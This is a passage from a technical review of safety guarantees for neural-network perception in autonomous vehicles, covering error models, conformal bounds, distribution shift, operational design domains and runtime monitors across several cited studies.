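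Engineers often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. Suppose there is a condition φ on the starting position such that each scenario fails with probability at most ε when φ holds, and φ holds again for the systems that survive. Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

A search program looks for a suitable φ and raises ε until it finds one. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, it found one with ε = 0.306, which limits the failure probability to 52 per cent for two scenarios and 84 per cent for five. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, and the limit for ten scenarios is just under 10 per cent. These limits are often higher than the true values, and the researchers advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models of both vehicles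 are simplified.

For straight track segments, they found a φ with ε = 0, which gives a failure probability of zero for a track of any length. If this zero depends on the absence of certain errors from the test data, it has the same weakness as the zeros in the TaxiNet matrix, and the rule extends the zero to an unlimited number of steps. The test data contained about 1,000 simulated lidar readings for each state and segment, which is too few to rule out an error that occurs in 0.3 per cent of readings.

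### What the method still assumes

The method relies on experts to list every relevant condition. If nobody thinks of wet tarmac, the wet images end up in the bright and dark sets, and their errors are averaged with those of the dry images. Detecting an unlisted condition during operation is a separate problem.

The labels also have to be correct, both for the test images and in operation. The racing car's controller adapts to the current segment, and Watson and colleagues assume that it always has the correct segment label. They also treat changes between conditions as sudden, and leave gradual ones such as dusk to future work.

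The most demanding assumption is that errors are independent within each condition. In the five-miss example, the miss rate in clear encounters is 1 per cent. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is one in 10 billion. But the miss rate could also be 1 per cent because one obstacle in 100 is of a kind the detector always misses, while it always detects the rest. Five misses in a row would then occur in 1 per cent of clear encounters. An operator who assumed independence and kept the vehicle off the road in low sun would expect almost no collisions, but would have one in every 100 encounters.

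Engineers can split the conditions further, for instance by type of obstacle, but this requires more data, just as finer bins do. Watson and colleagues use the measured frequencies without confidence intervals.

A more cautious interval model allows the miss rate to be anywhere between 1 and 91 per cent at each step. This covers any sequence of clear and low-sun images without assuming how often the sun is low or how long it stays that way. The upper limit on the probability of five misses in a row is 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent, the same as if the sun were always low.

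### Do image-by-image tests predict failures?

If errors persist and accumulate, a network could do well on separate images and still drive badly. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared image-by-image and closed-loop tests of three networks from a public competition. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle rather than an estimate of position. The researchers generated 90 driving scenarios in a simulator. In the image-by-image test, a network passed a scenario if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

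The two tests disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of scenarios, depending on the network. Adding up the results for all three networks gives this table:

| | Passed image by image | Failed image by image |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the closed loop | 44 | 2 |
| Failed in the closed loop | 150 | 74 |

Of the 76 cases that failed the image-by-image test, 74 also failed in the closed loop, so failing the test reliably predicted closed-loop failure. Passing it was very weak evidence of closed-loop success, since 77 per cent of the 194 cases that passed still failed in the closed loop, compared with 83 per cent of all cases. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

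Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. Their image-by-image score can't show this build-up because it averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction. The invented aircraft with s′ = s − ŝ/2 shows why direction matters. If perception always reports a position 3 metres too far to the right, the aircraft settles 3 metres to the left of the line. If the error alternates between 3 metres to the right and 3 metres to the left, the aircraft ends up swinging between 1 metre right and 1 metre left of the line. The average size of the error is 3 metres in both cases.

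The rates of disagreement depend on the two pass marks, which the researchers matched by assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds. A stricter limit on the steering error would have failed more networks in the image-by-image test and caught more of the dangerous scenarios. The two tests' rankings of the scenarios don't depend on the pass marks, but they also agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation below 0.5 for every network. The researchers also looked for types of scenario in which the image-by-image test alone would be enough, but found none where they could expect the tests to agree with a probability above 71 per cent.

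*Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites a study by Codevilla and colleagues in which prediction error on recorded images did not correlate with driving quality, and two networks with similar errors could drive very differently. *Mind the Gap!* also found that closed-loop tests gave measurably different results in simulation and on physical vehicles, so simulated closed-loop tests are not a perfect reference either.

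All of these results compare a single average score with driving performance. A perception abstraction also accounts for the state, the controller and the dynamics, so the braking experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues is a more relevant test. Their widened intervals correctly predicted the closed-loop crash rate, although the images used to build them came from approaches at only 6 metres per second. Image-by-image data can therefore predict closed-loop failures if the model includes the rest of the system and a sufficient margin. However, the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius, so the experiment did not test the model on a kind of car that the detector persistently misses.

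### How long the misses last

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied how long misses persisted. They replaced the perception software in Apollo, an open-source driving system, with the true objects from a simulator and added artificial errors. In one scenario, the automated car follows another vehicle to a red light. They generated misses with a two-state Markov chain that switches between "detected" and "missed". One setting determined how often the vehicle was detected overall, and another how long each state lasted on average, up to 10 seconds.

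Raising the detection frequency prevented more collisions only up to a frequency of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection frequency if each gap was short. The size of this effect probably depends on the driving system and the scenario. *PEM* (2023), a later paper on such error models, says only that continuous intervals of missed detections may raise "slightly higher safety concerns" than sporadic ones. It adds that no perception metric generalises easily to every driving policy.

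A two-state chain is also a simple way to add persistence to a safety model. If m is the overall miss rate and a is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the probability of five misses in a row is m × a⁴. The values from the low-sun example, m = 0.1 and a = 0.83, give 4.7 per cent. The true value is 6.2 per cent, so the chain still underestimates the risk, but by far less than the independent model, which gives 0.001 per cent. The chain requires one additional state variable, which records whether the detector missed the object in the previous image.

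### Tracking over several images

A tracker, which stores detected objects from one image to the next, works very well against independent misses. If a tracker in the five-miss example lets the vehicle tolerate nine misses in a row instead of four, harm requires ten misses, which the independent model gives a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. In the low-sun case, the probability falls only from 6.2 to 3.9 per cent. The tracker can fill short gaps, but if low sun hides an obstacle from the first image onwards, there is no earlier detection for it to use.

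Tracking can also introduce errors. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who crosses the road away from a crosswalk. Their artificial perception system detected her in every frame, so a test that counted only missed detections would have found no errors. But the system sometimes lost her track, and the software then treated her as a new object. Safety decreased as the probability of losing the track increased. When that probability approached 50 per cent, the software could no longer estimate her speed, did not predict that she would cross, and did not brake. The researchers compare this with the Tempe collision, where the vehicle's software discarded an object's history whenever its class changed.

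A safety model of a system with a tracker has to include the tracker's memory, m. The estimate depends on m as well as the current picture, so h(o) becomes h(o, m), and a table of error probabilities for each state s is no longer sufficient. For a tracker that drops an object after nine misses, m must at least count the misses so far, from 0 to 9. A braking model with 20 distance bins then needs 200 states instead of 20. If the controller also uses the object's speed, the model must also include the stored positions or the speed estimate, and the rules for when the software deletes them. Cleaveland and colleagues' braking model doesn't need m because its controller has no memory and responds only to the latest detection.

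Engineers could instead treat the detector and tracker as one component and measure the errors in its output. This keeps the model small, but the tracker makes successive errors more alike because it carries an old position or a wrong speed into later images. The independence assumption is even less accurate here than for the detector alone.

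## Whether the test data represent operation

The error rates and bounds so far describe perception on test data. They also describe perception in operation if the test data are representative. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error rate in operation with an operational profile O, which gives the probability O(x) that the system meets the input x. If N(x) is the network's output and f(x) is the correct one, the error rate is

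Σ O(x), summed over every input x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

The result depends on both the network and the profile, so a test set with a different profile can give a misleading error rate for the same network.

Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent by night. On a test set with 90 per cent daytime images, its miss rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8 per cent.

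If half of the images in operation come from night driving, the miss rate is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11 per cent.

Engineers who know both rates and the new mix can recalculate the overall rate, but the result depends heavily on the night images, which are scarce. A test set of 1,000 images contains only 100 taken at night. With 20 misses among those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the night miss rate runs from 13 to 29 per cent. The overall miss rate in operation could then be anywhere from about 7 to 16 per cent, even if the daytime rate were known exactly.

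### Different states or different errors

Test data can fail to represent operation in three ways. The controller may bring the system into states that were rare in the tests. Perception may behave differently in the same state, for example because the lens is dirty. Or the test images may come from a simulator or a staged scene that differs from real operating conditions.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) explains why a new controller undermines some abstractions less than others. It distinguishes control-based shift, a change in which states the system visits, from deployment shift, a change in the error probabilities within a given state. A table with a separate row for each state remains valid under control-based shift because each row comes only from images taken in that state.

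A conformal bound on single errors has no such protection, because it averages over the states in the calibration data. In the earlier example, the bound held for 99 per cent of images near the centre line and for none of those farther out. If a new controller lets the aircraft spend 20 per cent of its time farther out instead of 4 per cent, coverage falls from 95 to 79 per cent, although perception has not changed. Separate rows for near and far states would still be correct.

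Even a separate row may no longer apply if the new controller changes where the system spends its time within a bin, for example by letting the aircraft drift from the inner to the outer edge of the outer-right bin. The tests must also have included the state.

Deployment shift invalidates any table because it changes the rows themselves. But whether a change counts as deployment shift depends partly on how engineers define the state. If the state includes day or night, more night driving only changes the mix of states, and the rates of 2 and 20 per cent remain correct. If the state contains only the distance to the pedestrian, the same change appears as a rise from 3.8 to 11 per cent at every distance, as if the detector had become worse. Splitting the TaxiNet data into bright and dark images, as Watson and colleagues did, therefore protects against a change in the mix of lighting, but not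 against a change in the mix of conditions left out of the state.

Scarbro and Mangal replace each error probability with a confidence interval, and suggest that this makes their model robust to deployment shift. The intervals probably help only with very small shifts. A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a change in the weather. With 38 misses in 1,000 images, it runs from about 2.7 to 5.2 per cent, far below the 11 per cent miss rate in operation. More test images with the same unrepresentative mix would only narrow the interval. The paper's formal guarantee is more limited than the suggestion, since it holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals.

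### Checking a model against a new environment

Peper and colleagues propose a way to check this condition with data from the new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. **Build an interval model.** Divide the states and estimates into bins, here called tiles for the states. Collect estimates for each tile in the old environment E, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate. Then use the controller and the dynamics to work out which tiles the system could reach next from anywhere in the present one. The result is an interval Markov decision process, the type of model that Cleaveland and colleagues used for the braking car.
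2. **Verify the model.** PRISM computes the lowest probability of a safe run that is possible with any error probabilities in the intervals and any of the permitted next tiles.
3. **Validate the model.** Collect new runs in the new environment E′ and count the estimates in each tile. From these counts, calculate how probable it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals.

The third step uses Bayesian statistics, starting from the assumption that every possible set of error probabilities for a tile is equally likely. Updating on the new counts gives a Dirichlet distribution. A program draws many sets of error probabilities from this distribution, and the share that fits inside the intervals is the confidence for that tile.

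The pedestrian detector can serve as a one-tile example, with the interval from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent:

| New data | Confidence that the old interval contains the new miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 images, half of them at night, 110 misses | practically 0 |
| 1,000 images with the old mix, 38 misses | about 96% |
| 100 images with the old mix, 4 misses | about 47% |

Confidence can be low even if the environment has not changed. In the last row, it is low because 100 images leave the miss rate too uncertain to place inside the interval.

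The complete guarantee uses a separate failure probability for each step. (Here α is one of these probabilities, not the table of error probabilities α(s, ŝ).)

| Symbol | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| α | the chance that the model does not contain the real system in E | data from E |
| β | the chance that a run of the model is unsafe | calculation with PRISM |
| γ | the chance that the model does not contain the real system in E′ | data from E′ |

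For the old environment, the guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr[ Pr(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about runs of the system, and the outer one is about whether the data led to a correct model. For the new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α, and the outer probability becomes a degree of belief based on the new data rather than the frequency with which such data would give a correct model.

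α no longer appears in the guarantee for E′, which holds however the intervals were obtained, as long as they contain the new error probabilities. But a smaller α still widens the intervals. This makes them more likely to contain those probabilities, but it also lowers the guaranteed safety because PRISM computes the worst case over a larger range. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

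### Results of the two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent without a camera moves through a 12-by-12-unit square towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with random noise. It must come within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The researchers divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. For ten starting positions, the model's guaranteed probability of success was between 69 and 84 per cent.

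They then collected 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. In four of these nothing had changed, and in the other ten they added a constant error to the estimates. The table shows how the validation step performed:

| Environments | Share of successful runs | Confidence (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unchanged | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 10 shifted | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0 |

The separation is perfect, but the shifted cases were easy to recognise because about half or more of the runs failed in each one. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those environments were inside or outside the model. Those smaller shifts are probably the hardest for an engineer to judge by other means.

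The guaranteed success rate also depends on tile size. In a separate test, it was 3.6 per cent with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5 per cent at 0.75 units and 99.98 per cent at 0.5 units. A low guaranteed rate may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than an unsafe system. The main test also used 0.5-unit tiles, so the two tests must have differed in some other setting.

The second case study is Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. For two starting states, it guaranteed with 99.91 per cent probability that the car would reach the goal within 200 steps. In both, the car starts on the final slope, already moving quickly towards the goal, and would reach it in about three or four steps. These results don't cover the rocking back and forth that makes the problem difficult.

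The researchers validated this model on 50 further runs with the same level of image noise as before, but they report no validation on noisier images. So their evidence that the method recognises a new environment comes from the first case study, which contains no learned perception.

### From single tiles to the whole system

The validation step gives a confidence for each tile, but the guarantee needs a single value for the whole model. Peper and colleagues use the median over all tiles. They considered using the lowest value instead, but it was often very low just because a tile had little data.

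A high median can hide low confidence in the tiles that matter most. The TaxiNet model has 15 tiles, each a combination of distance and heading, and six of them are at the outer edges of the taxiway. If confidence is 95 per cent in the nine inner tiles and zero in the outer six, the median is still 95 per cent. The aircraft leaves the taxiway from the outer tiles, so the safety calculation would depend on the error probabilities that no longer hold.

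The proof of the guarantee requires the model to contain the new system in every tile at once. The method treats the tiles as independent, so the probability of this is the product of their separate confidences, and even the lowest single confidence would overstate it. For 15 tiles at 95 per cent each, the product is 46 per cent. In the waypoint study, the highest median confidence for an unchanged environment was 0.78. If the runs passed through 100 tiles, at least 50 of them had a confidence of 0.78 or less, so the product is at most about 4 in a million.

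This doesn't mean the agent was unsafe, since all its runs in the unchanged environments succeeded. The real system can lie slightly outside a few intervals and still be safe. The median is better treated as a warning score than as the 1 − γ in the guarantee. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing validation on the states that contribute most to the safety result, which would make the score more relevant. Engineers could also skip the containment question, draw complete sets of error probabilities from the updated distribution, and calculate the failure probability for each set.

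A similar problem affects α. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile, but not among the tiles. With α = 5 per cent, the intervals in any one tile all contain their true values with at least 95 per cent confidence, but on average up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have an interval that misses. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this by dividing the failure probability among all pairs of states and outputs, which makes the intervals wider.

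The two papers also differ in how they treat estimates that never occurred in the data. The algorithm by Peper and colleagues computes intervals only for the estimates observed in each tile and leaves the rest unspecified. If the software treats a missing interval as zero, the model has the same weakness as the zeros in the TaxiNet matrix. With 200 observations in a tile, an unseen error could still have a probability of up to 1.5 per cent, and with 100 observations up to 3 per cent. If the validation step skips estimates without an interval, a new environment could produce a new kind of error without lowering the confidence.

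Scarbro and Mangal keep an unseen output in the model by giving its probability a positive upper limit, as the Clopper–Pearson interval did in the earlier taxiway example. With 15 states, 15 outputs and 740 images per state, the limit is about 1.2 per cent if the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability is set at 5 per cent.

### Whether provable guarantees are achievable

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical systems with neural networks need. They consider two groups of methods.

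Formal verification can prove that a network's output stays correct for every small change to a given image. As of 2023, the methods with the strongest guarantees worked on networks of up to about 10,000 neurons, while practical networks have millions. Methods for larger networks estimate robustness from samples or compute bounds that gradually approach the true value.

Testing works on networks of any size, but it can only find faults, not prove their absence. Engineers who test conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. The corresponding measure for a network is the share of neurons that the tests have activated, and it correlates only weakly with defects. A neuron also has no clear meaning, unlike a variable in a program. Tests that use realistic images find more relevant faults, but they can't guarantee that no faults remain either.

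The argument also relies on a difference between software and neural networks. Safety engineers can sometimes argue that a carefully developed program may contain no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues consider this implausible for a neural network because failures are so easy to find.

The limit on network size could rise as verification software improves. Changes that occur in operation, such as rain or low sun, are a more lasting obstacle. They differ from small changes to known images, and their effect on the image still has no mathematical description.

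As an alternative, they propose a statistical guarantee for a network that runs with a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs that produce similar values inside the network and draws a box around each group. It accepts the network's output when a new input falls in a box of cases the network handled well, and rejects it when the input falls in a box of cases the network got wrong.

The first part of the guarantee limits the error rate inside each box. If a good box contains 500 independent recorded inputs and the network got 5 of them wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error rate in that box to about 6.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, assuming that engineers drew the box before collecting these inputs. The second part estimates how often a future input will fall inside one of the boxes. Together, the two parts should show with at least 1 − δ confidence that the overall error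 rate is below ε, but Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation to future work.

They acknowledge that such a guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures can't happen, but consider such a proof infeasible because the environment is uncertain. The statistical guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the recorded inputs came from, so engineers need to collect data from operation, and collect it again when operation changes.

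### Shifts with an observable cause

A system may be able to adapt its error bound if it can observe what has changed. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle that must avoid other moving vehicles. A predictor estimates where the other vehicles will go, and conformal prediction bounds its errors. These errors depend on an observable quantity such as traffic density or visibility.

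The researchers train a generative model on prediction errors recorded under several values of this quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures the current value, and the model generates hundreds of synthetic errors for that value. The vehicle computes a conformal bound C from these errors and plans a path that stays at least C away from the others.

Because the synthetic errors may differ from the real ones, the method, called robust conformal prediction, adds a safety margin. Suppose each real error can be paired with a synthetic error that differs from it by at most r. If 90 per cent of the synthetic errors are below C, then at least 90 per cent of the real ones are below C + r.

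Such a margin suits a shift that makes all errors somewhat larger, but it is less suitable if the new environment occasionally produces a gross error. If all synthetic errors are below 2 metres and one real error in 50 is 11 metres, r has to be at least 9 metres. Another version of the method lets a small share of errors change by any amount. Here, engineers would choose the bound that covers 92 per cent of the synthetic errors instead of 90, to leave room for the 2 per cent that are gross errors.

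Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They created ten environments in which the agents moved sideways by different amounts, and used five of them to train the generative model. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The bounds were supposed to hold in 90 per cent of runs.

| Source of the bound | Result when the vehicle planned once, at the start |
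|---|---|
| Fixed data from one environment | frequent safety violations |
| Synthetic errors for the observed speed, no margin | some violations |
| Synthetic errors with a margin | almost no violations, and bounds held as intended |

The last row applies to all ten environments, including the five that the model had not seen in training. When the vehicle replanned at every step, it avoided many collisions even where the bounds failed more often than intended. A failed bound is therefore not always dangerous, because the vehicle can correct its plan.

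The guarantee requires r to be large enough, and the researchers say that nobody can determine a sufficient value without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data recorded under the same conditions or, if no such data exist, under the most similar conditions on record. This assumes that errors change gradually between recorded conditions. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a safe path at every step, which becomes harder as the margin grows.

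The experiment concerns the movement of other agents, not errors in interpreting images. A camera system could use the same idea for fog if it could measure visibility reliably, but the network's errors might have several causes at once. Computing time could also be a problem, because planning with 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors took up to half a second per step, while each step of the vehicle model lasts an eighth of a second.

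If only the mix of states has changed and engineers know the new mix, other conformal methods can give more weight to calibration errors from states that have become more common. Adaptive methods adjust the bound during operation according to recent errors, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that these guarantee coverage only on average over time. The average can be met even if the bounds fail for a short period, and a collision may happen during that period.

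### Simulated images

Many experiments in earlier sections used simulated images, because a simulator can produce thousands of labelled images in any weather. For a perception abstraction, these images need to cause the same errors as real images in the same state, whether or not they look real to a person. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a photorealistic image is not necessarily a real one.

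*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares real and generated versions of the same 96 driving scenes. The real images came from KITTI. Ten image generators produced the other versions, using data from Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some KITTI drives. The researchers ran three networks on both versions, which output a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

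With the baseline generator, the drivable areas found in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38 per cent on average. Visual similarity predicted this overlap poorly, since the generator whose images differed most from their Virtual KITTI targets had the highest overlap, at 58 per cent.

Even when a network's outputs for a real image and its generated counterpart agree, they may depend on different parts of the two images. A steering network could rely on the lane markings in the real image and on an artefact in the sky in the generated one. To test for this, the researchers searched for a small change to each image that would shift the output by a set amount. The changed pixels map the areas that most affect the output, and the researchers compared the maps for the two images.

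In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8 per cent), appearance and output matched relatively well but the maps differed by a relatively large amount. The expected share would be 13.5 per cent if agreement in appearance and output were unrelated to agreement between the maps, so the first is almost no help in predicting the second. The researchers classified each comparison by its rank among the others, so the 426 cases are not a count of dangerous failures.

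To check whether the maps can detect a known difference, they trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch in the corner of the image that encoded the steering angle, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, while the maps for the second copy and the original were not. This is good evidence that the method can find a difference that the outputs don't show, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the other two networks they studied.

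The measurements are less reliable for individual generators. A second method of producing the maps agreed well with the first for the drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Training the generators to produce matching maps brought no significant improvement. Safaei and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. A mismatch can be a reason to reject or review simulated evidence, but other concerns remain even when the maps match.

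If engineers have some real runs, they can directly compare error rates in the simulator and on the road. They could use the validation step of Peper and colleagues, with the simulator as the old environment and the road as the new one. This would test the property that a perception abstraction needs, but only for the conditions in the real runs. Engineers often use a simulator for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to record, so there may be no real images of those conditions to compare.

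## Operating conditions and checks that they still hold

An operational design domain (ODD) such as "daylight, dry road" lists the permitted conditions, but not how often each one occurs or which ones occur together. The ODD alone is therefore not enough to judge whether test data are representative.

### What an ODD leaves open

Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary daylight and 30 per cent when the car drives towards a low sun. Both cases fall within the condition "daylight, dry road". One operator runs a midday service and faces a low sun in 1 per cent of its driving. Another takes commuters east in the morning and west in the evening, and faces a low sun in 15 per cent. Weighted averages, calculated as in the day-and-night example, give miss rates of about 1.3 per cent for the first operator and 5.4 per cent for the second.

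Both operators have stayed inside the ODD. If engineers tested the detector only on midday images, they could truthfully write that all their tests took place inside the ODD, but the second operator's miss rate would still be four times the one they reported.

A worst-case contract needs only a set of environment conditions E. An operational design domain (ODD) can supply that set, as long as the contract holds for every condition in it, including low sun. Error probabilities and conformal bounds need a distribution over those conditions, so engineers have to add frequencies to the ODD, for instance from routes and timetables.

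Combinations of conditions are hard to write down. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into a taxonomy of the parameters and their ranges and an ontology of how the parameters depend on each other. They consider many of these dependencies, such as those involving the weather, almost impossible to define in advance. In Li and colleagues' simulated landings, the effect of glare depended on one such combination, the sun's angle together with the ambient light.

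Even a precise ODD includes inputs that a network handles badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign from the few training images that contain it. It may also have failed to learn another European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

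### Drawing the boundary from data

If experts can't describe the combinations, records from operation may help. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, published a method that derives an ODD from such records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured quantities, such as altitude and speed. The method has five steps:

1. Sort the records into conditions that belong to the ODD and conditions known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside, and merge near-identical ones among the rest.
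2. Place a smooth bump around each remaining inside record, with a height of 1 at the record itself that falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps are wide where records lie close together and narrow where a record is isolated.
3. Combine the bumps into one score. If a₁ to a_N are their heights at condition x, the score is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N). Two bumps with heights of 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 0.8.
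4. If a known outside condition scores too high, shrink the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeat until all such conditions score low enough.
5. Use conformal prediction on the records set aside to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future inside records, such as 10 per cent. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

The main test used early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 records for the version that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal one. The researchers could check the results because they knew the true ODD of each version. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. However, it accepted only 59 per cent of the conditions inside the true ODD for the vertical version and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because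 the records did not cover large parts of the ODD. The 10 per cent limit on wrong exclusions applies only to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones, but half of the test conditions were sampled uniformly instead.

A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. The researchers compared the hull with the new method on a region they had excluded from the vertical system's ODD. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of the test points there, and the new method 4.2 per cent. When the new method was also given records from that region, marked as outside the ODD, its figure fell to 0.55 per cent. This correction is possible only for dangerous conditions that somebody has already recorded and recognised as dangerous.

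Where data are sparse, the narrow bumps tend to leave out valid conditions, which is usually the cautious error. But in a test on an artificial ODD with five parameters and sparse records, the default bump width made the derived region too large. With that width and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the derived and true regions was at most 2.9 per cent of their combined volume. With narrower bumps it reached 59.1 per cent. Since wider bumps can only enlarge the region, the default region must have been too large by a factor of roughly 20. A threshold from step 5 may be stricter than 0.5, and in this test it kept wrong exclusions close to the target. But the target does not limit wrongly accepted conditions, which are more dangerous.

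The derived ODD also doesn't show how often each condition occurred. Step 1 merges near-identical records, so a condition that the system met 10,000 times shapes the boundary no more than one it met once. The boundary also doesn't separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. Christensen and colleagues point out that an unsafe condition stays inside the ODD if it is among the accepted records. They have not tested the method under distribution shift. Unrecorded quantities, such as the direction of the sun, can't influence the boundary.

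### Monitoring during operation

A boundary helps during operation only if the system can detect when it has crossed that boundary. A runtime monitor can check the conditions directly, for example with a clock or a rain sensor. It can also check the network's inputs, outputs or, as the TaxiNet guard does, internal values.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those the network learned from. A typical detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety argument needs such checks because its claims hold only within the ODD, and in a complex environment it isn't obvious when the system has left it. They add that engineers must plan the response to an alarm, including the immediate action, an assessment of its impact and a way to fix the cause. The system should also log violations, since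 these could invalidate the argument.

A detector that measures unfamiliarity can miss errors and raise alarms about harmless inputs. Pictures of the European sign that the network failed to learn may look just like its training images, so the detector is unlikely to raise an alarm. A newly painted bridge might trigger one because it looks unlike anything in the training data, even if it has no effect on the estimated distance to the car ahead. Such unnecessary alarms interrupt the service and give developers a reason to make the detector less sensitive.

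A monitor that uses the same camera as the network can fail when the network does. If haze completely hides a distant car, the image may look like an ordinary empty road to both. A different type of sensor is less likely to fail in the same way, although bad weather can affect several sensors at once. If the monitor is itself a neural network, it needs its own evidence. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work for this reason, noting that such a detector would need its own ODD.

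### Margins that grow with uncertainty

With an alarm, a system can only carry on as normal or give up. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, November 2025) proposes a more gradual response. Its system assumes a larger perception error when the network is less certain, and so drives more cautiously. Unlike the method by Rahaman and colleagues, it doesn't need to measure what has changed in the environment.

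The method uses an uncertainty score U for each sensor reading. One way to get the score is a deep ensemble, a group of networks (five, for example) that developers train separately on the same task. The more their estimates disagree, the higher the score. A cheaper way, called SCOD, uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to the new reading with a stored summary of the training data. The rest of the method works as follows:

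1. Collect readings with known true states from the same distribution as the training data, and discard those with unusually high or low scores.
2. For each remaining reading, divide the error by the score. Call the largest of these ratios φ.
3. During operation, assume that the error may be as large as φ × U.
4. Change the planned command as little as possible so that it would be safe for any error within this margin.

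If φ is 0.04 metres, a score of 5 gives a margin of 20 centimetres and a score of 50 gives 2 metres. (The actual method computes a ratio for distance and another for angle and combines them.)

Yun and Azizan tested this on a simulated model racing car with lidar. The network had learned to locate round obstacles with a radius of up to half a metre, but the test used squares, triangles and stars 1.5 to 2 metres across. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

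| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from a deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The deep ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar readings from familiar ones, yet the car got stuck in two-thirds of the runs. The ensemble's scores rose so much for the new shapes that the error margins often left the car no way past the obstacle. A good novelty detector therefore doesn't necessarily produce a useful error margin.

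The SCOD version did much better, but its margin contained the true distance only about 21 per cent of the time. The theory behind the safety filter requires the error to stay within the margin, so the theory can't explain why there were no collisions. Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance and note that high coverage was not their goal. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the collision rate for runs like these is below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The filter also received the obstacle's true size, which a real car would have to estimate.

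Step 1 strongly affects the result. The researchers normally kept only readings whose score was within one standard deviation of the average. When they widened the range to five, a few outliers more than doubled the ratio for distance, and the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1 to 28.3 per cent.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either version of the margin. The robot had no goal to reach, so this experiment can't show how much useful movement remained.

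In all these tests, the score rose when perception became unreliable. If a picture were misread but still scored low, the margin would stay narrow and the system would continue as normal. Yun and Azizan therefore make their safety claims conditional on the score's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### How much risk a monitor leaves

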